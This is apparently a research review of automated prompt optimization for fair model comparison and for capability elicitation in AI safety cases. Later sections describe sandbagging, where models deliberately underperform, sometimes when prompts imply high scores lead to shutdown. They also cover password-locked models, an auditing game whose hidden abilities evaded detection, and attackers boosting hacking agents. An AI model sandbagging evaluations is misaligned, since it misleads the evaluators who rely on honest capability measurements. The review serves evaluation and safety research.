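The table gives each model's baseline accuracy and its average change in points with each optimizer. A dash means all three searches returned the seed prompt.

| Model | Baseline | BootstrapFewShot | BootstrapRandomSearch | COPRO | GEPA | MIPROv2 | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
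| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +1.3 | n/a |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 | – | +0.7 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | +6.1 | +6.9 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +6.7 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | −8.5 | – | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 | – |
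| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | −3.0 | −1.3 | – | +0.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 |

Four models (Jev, Qwen, DeepSeek and Flash Lite) each made at least one statistically significant gain. Without correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 47 combinations had significant gains, and chance alone would produce about two. The tests compare repeated runs on the same 559 puzzles, so they don't show whether a gain of half a point would hold on new ones. At 30% accuracy, a score has a standard error of 1.9 points from the choice of puzzles alone.

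The best optimizer depended on the model. GEPA scored about a point higher than SIMBA on Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude Haiku, but 6.9 points lower on Flash Lite.

If an evaluator uses only one optimizer, the ranking of the three strongest subject models depends on which one, even though every model gets the same search. Flash Lite comes third, behind Luna and Muse, with GEPA or COPRO, but first with any of the other four optimizers. GEPA left Flash Lite at least 6.9 points below its ceiling, apart from sampling error, while no other optimizer found a prompt for Muse that beat GEPA's by more than about half a point.

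Lesort and colleagues report that Flash Lite overtakes Luna and Muse when each model gets its best optimizer. But its final lead over Muse is only 1.1 points, and they picked each model's best optimizer by its test score, so a safer conclusion is that Flash Lite caught up after starting more than five points behind.

The optimizers ran with default settings, and their budgets were not equalized. GEPA's setting allowed about 3,400 scored examples per search, whereas BootstrapFewShot builds one set of demonstrations without comparing alternatives. The results therefore can't show which optimizer works best on a given budget. Comparing models under one optimizer is safer, because the optimizer's settings were nearly the same for every model.

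Liu and colleagues found that, at an equal budget of 250 calls, the ranking of optimizers changed with the subject model. Their GEPA searches found no improvement and returned the seed prompt in 71% of runs on Gemma-4-31B and 95% of runs on Ministral-8B.

### What can favour one family

An answer format may suit some models better than others. The chess study told every text-writing model to return a move "without reasoning or labels". Luna and Muse reason before they give their final answer, and their outputs averaged 1,529 and 8,227 tokens, while Claude Haiku's averaged 12. For models that didn't already reason, the format discouraged the search from adding written reasoning, which produced most of the gains on HELM's benchmarks. This lowers the ceiling itself for such models. The comparison may be fair for prompts that ask only for a move, but it is weak evidence about how well Haiku could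 play if it wrote out its analysis.

The seed prompt can favor one model over another. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested prompts that ask a model to correct grammar with as few changes as possible. Adding a list of 25 error categories to a prompt with examples raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered those of four other commercial models. When they used the longer prompt as a seed, the search dropped the list for GPT-4.1-mini, replaced it for Gemini 3 Flash, and kept it for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A search can fix an unsuitable seed, but doing so uses part of the budget.

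An optimizer model might also write prompts that suit its own family. *Rethinking Prompt Optimizers* (2025) includes a baseline in which each model rewrites its own prompts, on the theory that the rewrites should match its preferences. If so, related models may share some of the advantage. In the SAP study, GPT-4o rewrote the prompts for five unnamed models, so readers can't tell whether any of those models came from OpenAI.

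On chess, a Gemini model wrote the prompts and another Gemini model, Flash Lite, gained the most, but their shared family explains little of the gain. Flash Lite gained 6.1 and 6.9 points from the two optimizers that use no optimizer model, and only 0.7 from GEPA, which relies heavily on the optimizer model's advice. Its best prompts came from SIMBA and consisted mostly of examples. Some of the improvement may have come from better formatting, since 4.9% of Flash Lite's moves were illegal or unreadable at baseline.

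Karpo and Chernodub's results also give no sign of a family advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all their tuned prompts, with some guidance from the researchers, but Gemini 3 Flash gained more on the development set than Claude Sonnet did (3.8 points compared with 1.9). *Tuning LLM-based Code Optimization via Meta-Prompting* (2025) reports that prompt-writing models from three major providers were about equally effective. But equal averages don't rule out a bias, because each model could favour its own family by the same amount.

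The family of the language model that judges answers during the search can also affect the result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes two searches for prompts on ethical reasoning that differed only in the judge. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote and judged the answers. In the other, a Grok model judged them, and the resulting prompt did better on every measure. With the prompt from the all-Claude search, an Anthropic judge counted 0.80 more stakeholders in Claude Haiku's answers than a judge from another company did. With the other prompt, the gap was 0.46. The comparison includes only one search of each kind, but it is a reason to use exact scoring rules or judges from several companies.

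Output limits can make a comparison unfair whether they are shared or set for each model. Lesort and colleagues set them separately to avoid cutting off answers, from 512 tokens for Qwen and DeepSeek to 16,384 for Muse. A shared limit of 1,024 tokens would have cut off an average-length output from Luna. But a 512-token limit leaves little room for long reasoning, so it can hold back a model that usually gives short answers when a prompt found by the search asks it to reason at length.

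Refusals raise a similar problem, because a model gets no credit for a question it declines to answer. Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting site Metaculus, ran prompt searches on questions about future events. DeepSeek-R1, which he used through an outside hosting company, refused some questions that other providers' models answered, and it refused one of them only under some prompts. A search may therefore raise a model's score by ending its refusals, a gain that isn't available to a model that never refuses. If the search fails to end them, the score is a weaker measure of forecasting skill.

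The last problem is which unit to measure the budget in. The next table uses the chess study's baseline measurements to show how many calls fit within the same number of tokens (input plus output) or the same amount of money.

| Model | Output tokens per call | Seconds per call | Calls for 1 million tokens | Calls for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 1.2 | 1,520 | 1,410 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 0.7 | 2,170 | 5,920 |
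| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 20.9 | 510 | 520 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 86.2 | 120 | 600 |

Search budgets can be made equal across models in calls, tokens or money. With equal calls, Luna produces 127 times as many output tokens as Claude Haiku. With equal tokens, Luna gets four times as many calls as Muse, but with equal money it gets slightly fewer calls than Muse. Equal calls are the most natural choice for estimating the most a model can do, since the search can then test the same number of prompts on the same number of examples for each model. A company with a fixed budget may care more about equal money, which would give Flash Lite about 11 times as many calls as Luna.

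A budget that is the same for every optimizer may still differ between subject models. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) measures the budget in evaluations of single examples, because the optimizers it compares define a round differently. For each combination of benchmark and subject model, it sets the budget to the number of evaluations that its own method, Forge, used. Two subject models could therefore get different budgets on the same benchmark.

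### Prompts moved from one model to another

If tuned prompts worked equally well on all models, an evaluator could search once and use the resulting prompt for every model. Karpo and Chernodub tested whether they do by running four tuned prompts on four models. Their score gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections than to finding every error.

| Prompt | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
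|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 50.7 | 55.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 |
| Tuned for Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 56.7 |
| Tuned for GPT-4.1-mini | 42.2 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.5 | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Tuned for Gemini 3 Flash | 23.6 | 54.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |

Every model did best with its own prompt. The margins among the three commercial models are often small, and part of them may be selection bias, because each prompt was chosen from about 100 candidates on the same development sentences used for this comparison. Qwen3-8B's losses with the commercial models' prompts are far too large for selection bias to explain. With Gemini's prompt, it corrected only 7% of the errors, compared with 30% with the seed prompt. Testing every model with any one of the commercial models' prompts would have made Qwen3-8B look much weaker than it is.

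Prompts transferred between models more easily in the chess study. Lesort and colleagues took the best single prompt from each of seven models and tried it on all the others. Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved on the baseline, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. Jev's prompt helped all seven other models. Flash Lite's prompt had brought the largest gain on its own model but hurt five of the seven others. General guidance may have helped because the seed prompt contained no chess advice.

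*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports less success in transferring prompts between models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt tuned for one model lowered another's accuracy by 1.4 points from its baseline. *RLPrompt* (2022) had found, with much older models, that tuned prompts could transfer even from smaller models to larger ones, but that how well they transferred depended on both models.

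A prompt borrowed from another model can also show that a model's own search fell short. Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that DeepSeek averaged with GEPA, its own best optimizer. In *PMPO* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.0% on a navigation task with its own prompt and 86.0% with one tuned for the larger Qwen2.5-32B, an exception to the paper's claim that prompts consistently perform best on the model they came from. Apart from sampling error, the search on Llama therefore stopped at least about six points below the best score the model could reach.

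Wilson's preliminary results suggest that prompts transfer better within a model family than across families. His searches tried 100 prompts on 112 forecasting questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main optimizer model, and he then tested the best prompts on 230 other questions. The two best prompts for GPT-4.1 also scored higher than the seed prompt on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, but both scored lower than the seed on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1.

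This evidence is thin. Wilson ran each prompt only once, moved prompts from only one source model, and judged most of the differences from overlapping error bars. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best templates didn't transfer even within a family. Karpo and Chernodub used each commercial model's tuned prompt on a larger model from the same company. On a second grammar benchmark, these prompts raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 4.5 points and GPT-5.4's by 1.5, and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.2. They didn't try the prompts on larger models from other companies, so the gains may not depend on the models being from the same family.

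Searching separately for each model's prompt doesn't guarantee a fairer result either. With the seed prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 in Wilson's test and GPT-4.1 scored 15.0. With the first of the two prompts that each search returned, DeepSeek-R1 scored 16.3 and GPT-4.1 scored 21.5. The reversal is uncertain because the 90% intervals extend 4 to 7 points on either side of each score. But much of it comes from DeepSeek-R1's search returning a worse prompt than the seed.

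### Equal effort or best effort

One way to compare models is to give each the same budget. Another is to work on each model until nobody can improve its score, however much that takes. Machine-learning researchers have debated the same choice for hyperparameter tuning.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared several versions of the generative adversarial network, a type of model that learns to produce images. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, so apparent progress could come from a larger tuning budget rather than a better design. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark for the algorithms that train neural networks, therefore requires equal computing budgets when researchers use different tuning methods.

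Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argued that comparisons of training algorithms should account for how much tuning each one needs. They imagined one algorithm that performs best but only within a narrow range of settings, and another that performs slightly less well but over a wide range. Comparing only their best results favours the first, although most people with a small tuning budget would do better with the second.

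In experiments on nine tasks, the Adam algorithm with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every budget. Variants of stochastic gradient descent, an older method, were about 20% behind it at small budgets and still about 10% behind at the largest. Tuning all of Adam's settings also did worse at small budgets, but came within 2% to 3% of tuning only the learning rate as the budget grew.

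Choi and colleagues argued for comparing algorithms only by their best attainable results, because with enough tuning, an algorithm that includes another as a special case can never do worse than it. Teja S and colleagues replied that such a comparison in theory assumes an unlimited tuning budget. They also objected that Choi and colleagues had chosen the range of settings by hand for each task, which brings in knowledge that an automatic search wouldn't have.

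The same trade-off can occur with prompts. Suppose 2% of an optimizer model's candidate prompts raise model E's score from 60% to 85%, while 30% of them raise model F's from 60% to 75%. If scoring is perfect, the expected results are as follows:

| Prompts tried | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.6 | 74.6 |
| 46 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 75.0 |

Model E has a higher ceiling than model F, but it scores lower until the search has tried 46 prompts. A company that can try only ten prompts should choose F, and comparing the models at ten prompts each leads to that choice. Finding out which model can do more requires a much longer search on E. An equal budget measures performance after a given amount of tuning, which depends on both a model's ceiling and how easy it is to find good prompts for it. It estimates the difference in ceiling only if good prompts are equally easy to find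 for both models.

In a best-effort comparison, the developer with the most staff and computing power can search longest, so a lead may reflect spending. Extra work on one model brings its score closer to its own ceiling, provided the test questions stay hidden, but makes the comparison less fair unless rival models get enough work to reach theirs. For each model, an evaluator can report both an equal-budget score and the best held-out score anyone has obtained, along with the effort used to obtain it.

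### Making the comparison fairer

Running several optimizers on every model, and choosing the prompt that scores best on the selection examples, protects against an optimizer that fails on a particular family. In the chess study, this would have kept GEPA's weak result from determining Flash Lite's rank. Each added optimizer requires more compute, and the chosen prompts may still fall further short of the best possible performance for some models than for others.

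To test whether an optimizer model favours its own family, an evaluator has to swap optimizer models on subject models from at least two families. Swapping them on a single subject model, as Liu and colleagues did with BudgetAPO, can't show whether an optimizer favours its family or writes better prompts in general. In this invented example, families X and Y each have one optimizer model and one subject model.

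| Optimizer model | Subject model from X | Subject model from Y |
|---|---|---|
| From family X | 78 | 70 |
| From family Y | 74 | 76 |

If the X subject scores 4 points higher with the X optimizer than with the Y optimizer, and the Y subject scores 6 points higher with the Y optimizer, the average family advantage is 5 points. If the only difference were that one optimizer wrote better prompts for both subjects, the two differences would have opposite signs and cancel. With a standard deviation of 2 points between repeated searches, an estimate from four searches, one for each pairing of optimizer and subject, has a standard error of 2 points, so detecting a smaller bias would take several searches per pairing. None of the studies above ran this experiment.

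Trying all eight tuned prompts and the seed on each of the eight models, with 200 selection examples per model, would take 14,400 calls, compared with about 27,500 for eight GEPA searches at the chess study's setting. Each model is then given the prompt that scores highest on its selection examples. DeepSeek would probably have been given the chess prompt tuned for Jev, and Llama-3.1-8B one tuned for a larger Qwen model.

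Pooling the prompts found for each model can favor families with more models in the comparison, if prompts transfer better within a family than between families. A developer with five models would supply five prompts that suit its family, while a developer with one model would supply one. The evaluator can limit this bias by taking the same number of prompts from each family.

Reporting scores at several budgets shows whether the ranking depends on the budget. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020), a comparison of 15 training algorithms, used four tuning budgets because any single one may favour certain methods. For prompts, an evaluator might report scores after 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 calls. If one model leads at every budget, its lead doesn't depend on which of these budgets is used, although it may still depend on the optimizer. If the curves cross, as they do for models E and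 F, which model is better depends on how much tuning the user can do. Lesort and colleagues used only one setting per optimizer, so we can't tell from their results whether more calls would have found a better prompt for GPT-5.6 Luna, the one model whose average no optimizer improved.

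## Whether a failed search shows that a model lacks an ability

Safety evaluators often want to show that a model can't do something dangerous, such as help a novice break into a power company's computers. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) use "inability argument" to mean an argument that the system couldn't cause the harm even without safeguards. It can form part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, which were relatively well established, and that these arguments would lose their central role as models crossed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

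A failed prompt search looks like good evidence of inability. If software has tried hundreds of prompts and the model still fails at the task, perhaps nobody can make it succeed. But the conclusion that the model lacks the ability follows only if four things are true:

1. The search would have found a good prompt if one existed.
2. The prompt space covers what relevant users could try.
3. The model doesn't withhold the ability under those prompts.
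4. The test tasks represent the ability.

A failed search can't by itself show that a model lacks an ability. The best score the search finds falls short of the highest score any prompt could achieve by an unknown amount. If scores stop improving as the budget grows, that may only mean that one search method can't find better prompts.

### Testing the search on a model with a hidden ability

An evaluator can check a prompt search with a positive control, which is a model the evaluator knows has an ability that ordinary prompts don't bring out. If the search misses that ability, its failure on other models is weak evidence that they lack the ability. Laboratories that test water for a bacterium run the same kind of check by also testing a sample to which they have added the bacterium.

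Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models of this kind in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on representative inputs, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. They concede that it is hard to show that a model does not possess a capability, because an undiscovered prompt might bring it out.

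To make a password-locked model, they fine-tuned a model on two kinds of example. When the prompt contained a password, the target answer came from a strong model, and otherwise it came from a much weaker one. The locked model's score with the password shows what it can do, so the evaluator can measure how much of the hidden performance a method recovers without the password:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{score with password}-\text{locked score}}$$

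Greenblatt and colleagues used this design to test fine-tuning. In the programming task, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. Fine-tuning the locked model on a single good solution written by GPT-4 often restored most of its hidden performance. Four examples worked nearly as well as 512 on programming, mathematics and criticising code, but MMLU's multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. On criticising code, fine-tuning never quite raised the locked model's score to the level it reached with the password.

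Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the correct ones, recovered most of the performance on programming and on criticising code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

These experiments provide little evidence about prompt search. Greenblatt and colleagues describe their models as a poor fit for testing prompting, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts containing demonstrations, training against refusals, and fine-tuning on correct answers, all on password-locked models. Fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective, according to the summary in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026).

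*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave prompting a harder test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password, and a blue team had to identify those two. The red team built both from Llama-3.3-70B and trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises in which the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text called a flag.

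The blue team tried demonstrations and sixteen other system prompts. Cedar improved less under these prompts than two harmless models did. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking exercises, about 60% of the 13 points it gained when it received its password. That percentage is rough because the test had only 78 exercises and the blue team tried many prompts, so some of the 8 points may come from selection bias.

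Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration did much better. It raised Cedar's scores above those Cedar got with its password, and raised Oak's by about 35 points. Oak's gain was almost three times the gap between its scores with and without the password, so the demonstration probably taught Oak something as well as unlocking it. The blue team also kept each model's checkpoint with the highest evaluation score, which adds selection bias, but far too little to explain a gain of 35 points.

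The blue team worked from a list of prompts instead of using an optimizer that reads failures and revises. Such an optimizer might have done better, but it could also have missed both passwords. Cedar's was a string of reserved tokens that never occur in ordinary text. Failed answers contain no hint of such a string, so a search can succeed only if some other prompt also unlocks the ability. Oak's password was the layout of the tool descriptions. The model performed normally when they were indented by two spaces and badly with the usual four. A person could easily make that change, but MIPROv2 and GEPA normally leave the layout alone, so they would be unlikely to find it however large the budget.

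A useful control for prompt search therefore locks the ability behind a prompt that the search could plausibly generate, such as a request for a particular procedure. Greenblatt and colleagues came closer to this with some models, which they locked with a change of format instead of a password. An easier control is a task on which researchers know that one kind of prompt brings a large gain. For example, written reasoning greatly raised Llama2-70B's score on school mathematics, so an evaluator could start a search from a prompt that doesn't request reasoning and check whether the search adds that request.

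### How much a passed control proves

Let $q$ be the evaluator's estimate, before the search, that the model has the ability, and let $r$ be the chance that the search would reveal it if so. If a model without the ability never passes the test, then after a failed search the probability that the model has the ability is

$$\frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r)+(1-q)}$$

Suppose the probability $q$ that the model has the ability is 30% before the search. A failed search lowers that probability to 18% if the search finds hidden abilities half the time, and to 4% if it finds them 90% of the time.

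An evaluator can estimate $r$ with positive controls, but needs many of them. If a search succeeds on all of $n$ independent controls, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that $r$ is at least $0.05^{1/n}$. Five successes out of five give a lower limit of 55%, and ten out of ten give 74%. Reaching 90% takes 29 out of 29. Taylor and colleagues made ten models, including those for a practice game, and say that this is too few for statistical guarantees.

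Even if a search repeatedly finds the abilities hidden in the control models, this shows only that it can find those kinds of hidden ability. Researchers create password locks by brief fine-tuning, and other hidden abilities may be harder to unlock. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some networks from the start to hide an ability. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking networks that had learned to hide it later.

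A defender of the argument can reply that the evaluator doesn't need to prove that no good prompt exists. If a well-funded search with scored examples can't find a prompt that works, an attacker with less money and no examples probably can't either. This reply is good when the concern is one attacker working alone, but weaker for a model with millions of users, because only one of them has to find the prompt and publish it. If each of 300 people independently has a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%.

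### What users can do besides changing the prompt

A prompt can't run a program, look up today's news or change the model's weights, and attackers may be able to do all three.

| Method | What it can add | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt search | Better instructions and demonstrations | Text access and a way to score answers |
| Tools | Running code, searching, acting on other systems | Software that connects the model to them |
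| Repeated attempts | Successes that are rare in a single attempt | A way to recognise success and start again |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that no known prompt brings out, and some new ones | Access to training, with demonstrations or a scoring rule |

A model that seems unable to do a task can still be dangerous in practice, because an attacker may succeed just by running it many times. If the model has a 5% chance of solving the task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-0.95^k$, which is 40% for ten attempts and 79% for thirty.

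Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that repeated attempts work only if the attacker can tell when one has succeeded, which is often obvious in hacking, and can return to the starting point. An attacker can restart as often as they like when analysing a copied program on their own computer, but not when attacking a login page that locks the account after several failures.

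Wei and colleagues estimated how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with 8 hours on one H100 GPU and no outside help. The agent used the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder. They allowed five kinds of change: more attempts, more steps per attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, fine-tuning the model on its own successful solutions, and redesigning the agent's workflow. Within this budget, success on InterCode CTF rose by more than 40% relative to the starting agent. More attempts and more steps both helped, with diminishing returns.

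Unlike the searches in earlier sections, this method can give each exercise its own prompt. After a failed attempt, the model reads what went wrong and revises the prompt before trying the same exercise again. On an ordinary benchmark, nobody could achieve the resulting per-item maximum in practice. But a hacker can see which prompt worked, so the prompt ceiling may understate what a hacker could do.

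The best reply is to limit the claim to what the model's users could get it to do. If a company offers only text access, refuses to fine-tune the model for customers and limits the number of requests, a search over prompts covers more of what those users could try. It still doesn't cover everything, because customers can connect the model to their own tools. This reply doesn't work for a model with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune it. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction. Their definition of possessing a capability includes what users could reach through a company's interface, but not what they could easily reach by fine-tuning.

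Fine-tuning the model instead of searching for prompts can also underestimate the most it can do. Fine-tuning doesn't show how much the model would gain from tools, and training on demonstrations requires someone who can produce them. If the model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts, there may be no good demonstrations.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A low score may also come from a model that is concealing an ability during the evaluation, which is usually called *sandbagging*. The model might do this because someone trained it to, or because the prompt suggests that a high score would have bad consequences. Earlier work summarised in *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that leading models could strategically underperform when the prompt implied that showing high capability would lead to shutdown or the removal of their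 knowledge. The 2026 paper reports that such cues can have this effect on models that were not trained to deceive.

The effect depended on the task. In programming, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform, but then produced correct code. The study suggests that underperforming on purpose is harder when the program has to run. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model that says it will underperform has done so, or that a result from one kind of task applies to another.

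A prompt search gives some protection against cues that make a model perform below its ability. It selects prompts for high scores alone, so it tends to drop those that contain such cues. But it can't remove cues from the questions themselves, and the model may recognise a question about a dangerous subject as a safety test under any prompt.

A large gain from prompting doesn't necessarily mean that a model had been holding back. Some evaluators hoped to detect such models this way, expecting the right prompt to help them much more than it would help a harmless model. The blue team in Taylor and colleagues' game relied heavily on this idea, and it misled them. Harmless models sometimes improved as much as the underperforming ones or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. Comparing each suspected model with a trusted one didn't help, because different harmless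 models responded to different prompts.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged only Cedar fit to deploy, though Cedar was underperforming on many tasks. Reading Cedar's answers didn't help, because its mistakes closely resembled the genuine mistakes of the smaller model it had learned to imitate. The blue team had done much better in an easier practice game, where the underperforming models had learned from written instructions to do badly.

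A large gain from a prompt search is weak evidence that a model was deliberately underperforming, because prompt gains have many harmless causes, such as the formatting failures described in earlier sections. Given Cedar's result, a small gain is also weak evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

Another detector checks for scores below what guessing would produce. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing gets about 25% right. With 100 questions, a guesser scores 17 or lower only about 4% of the time, so a score of 10 would suggest that the model can identify the correct answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect people who feign memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested it on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding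 the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly, a model that always picks option B scores about 25%, the same as random guessing. The method also can't detect a model like Cedar, which imitates a weaker model that scores well above chance.

Training works better against underperformance than either detector. In the second phase of the game, the blue team could fine-tune the models, and Cedar's large gains from one demonstration exposed it. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to fine-tune the models on the hacking exercises, where a later check showed that doing so would have exposed Oak. Fine-tuning also raised one harmless model's GPQA score by 10 points, so it is more reliable for removing underperformance than for proving that a model was underperforming.

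The demonstration has to come from the task in question. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it wouldn't have exposed a model like Oak, which underperforms on only one kind of task. The type of training also matters, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid successful actions during reinforcement learning, and some of these models' scores stayed low throughout. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations quickly restored their performance.

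Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers trained or instructed to underperform. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that deliberately underperform without such training or instructions might be easier to catch, because their written reasoning might reveal the plan, or harder, because they might adapt to each attempt to bring out the ability. For current models, Taylor and colleagues expect basic monitoring to be enough in most cases. An evaluator with only text access should state that they assume the model was not deliberately underperforming, and one who can fine-tune the model should test that assumption.

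### From test tasks to real harm

Evaluators can't test a dangerous ability by letting a model attack a real power company, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues describe how to do this for hacking. The evaluator first describes a risk model, made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a more skilled "cybersecurity apprentice". The evaluator then picks exercises that require the same skills and measures whether the system does better on them than an apprentice would.

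This replaces a claim about the real ability with a claim about the exercises. The replacement is valid only if the exercises and the test conditions are representative. Goemans and colleagues want the safety case to state that assumption and support it with evidence such as expert opinion. They also want it to list defeaters, which are specific reasons the evidence might not support the claim.

One reason a failed search may not show inability is that a model can fail an exercise alone and still help a person complete it. The person can correct a wrong command, supply a missing password or ask a better question. An automated search can't measure this help, because it scores the model's own answers. Goemans and colleagues therefore allow for experiments that compare people working with and without the model.

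The exercises may also be harder than the harmful tasks they stand in for. Goemans and colleagues therefore start with the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage more difficult ones. But tasks don't have the same order of difficulty for every model. Taylor and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B scored 97% at noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, better than much larger models that surpass it on other tasks. A model might likewise fail an exercise that people find easy and succeed at a more dangerous one. For attacks unlike any seen before, there may be no suitable exercise, and Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release.

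The number of exercises also limits what a failed search can show. If a model solves none of 40 independent exercises with the best prompt found, its true success rate could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. A model with that success rate on every exercise would have about a 50% chance of solving a given exercise at least once in ten independent attempts. Ruling out success rates above 1% takes about 300 exercises with no successes, far more than most hacking tests contain.

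### What guidance and developers' reports say about prompts

Official guidance calls for evaluators to work hard on elicitation but doesn't require automated prompt search. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for the institute's own tests. Under the checklist, researchers should set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of the tuning process and report failures as well as successes. The checklist covers tools, agents and "exhausting prompt techniques that could improve model performance", including chain of thought. It also covers what attackers with different skills and computing power could achieve. It doesn't specify whether people or software should write the prompts.

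*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators more explicit advice. The network's members include the UK, the US, the EU and Japan. The document says evaluators can revise prompts "either manually or using LLM-based prompt optimisation", which is a form of automated search. Either way, it says, they should record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

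The network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls using the same data for tuning and reporting one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The percentages are only a starting point. On a benchmark of 200 questions, they leave 40 to 60 for the final score, which is few for concluding that a model lacks an ability. The document also excludes tests of agents, so it doesn't cover many of the hacking tests that safety cases depend on.

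The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal requirement. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods. These should minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and should match what potential misusers could do. The examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computing time per answer, but not automated search. The wording leaves open whether the state of the art includes automated search, and a regulator could one day decide that it does.

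Companies may also decline to sign the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by other means. The Act's requirements applied to new models from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to begin enforcing them a year later.

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, which reports on its abilities and risks. Wei and colleagues examined what testers had varied in the cybersecurity tests from two system cards from early 2025 and one government report.

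| Report | Attempts per task | Steps per attempt varied? | Prompts revised after failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 12 | No | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | No | No |
| UK and US institutes, o1 | 10 | Yes, up to 100 | No |

The evaluators spent their effort on repeated attempts, and none of the three reports describes a search over prompts. The Future of Life Institute's later comparison, which covers models from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Qwen3-Max, likewise lists extra computing, such as flexible token limits and scores for five attempts, in hacking and weapons-related tests. Readers of a system card can't judge a claim of inability without also knowing how many prompts the developer tried, who or what wrote them, and which data the developer used to choose among them.

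### Safety margins

Because elicitation is never complete, evaluators can leave a safety margin between the measured score and the level they consider dangerous. If $\hat S$ is the score, $T$ the dangerous level and $\Delta$ the margin, they treat the model as safe on this measure only if

$$\hat S+\Delta<T$$

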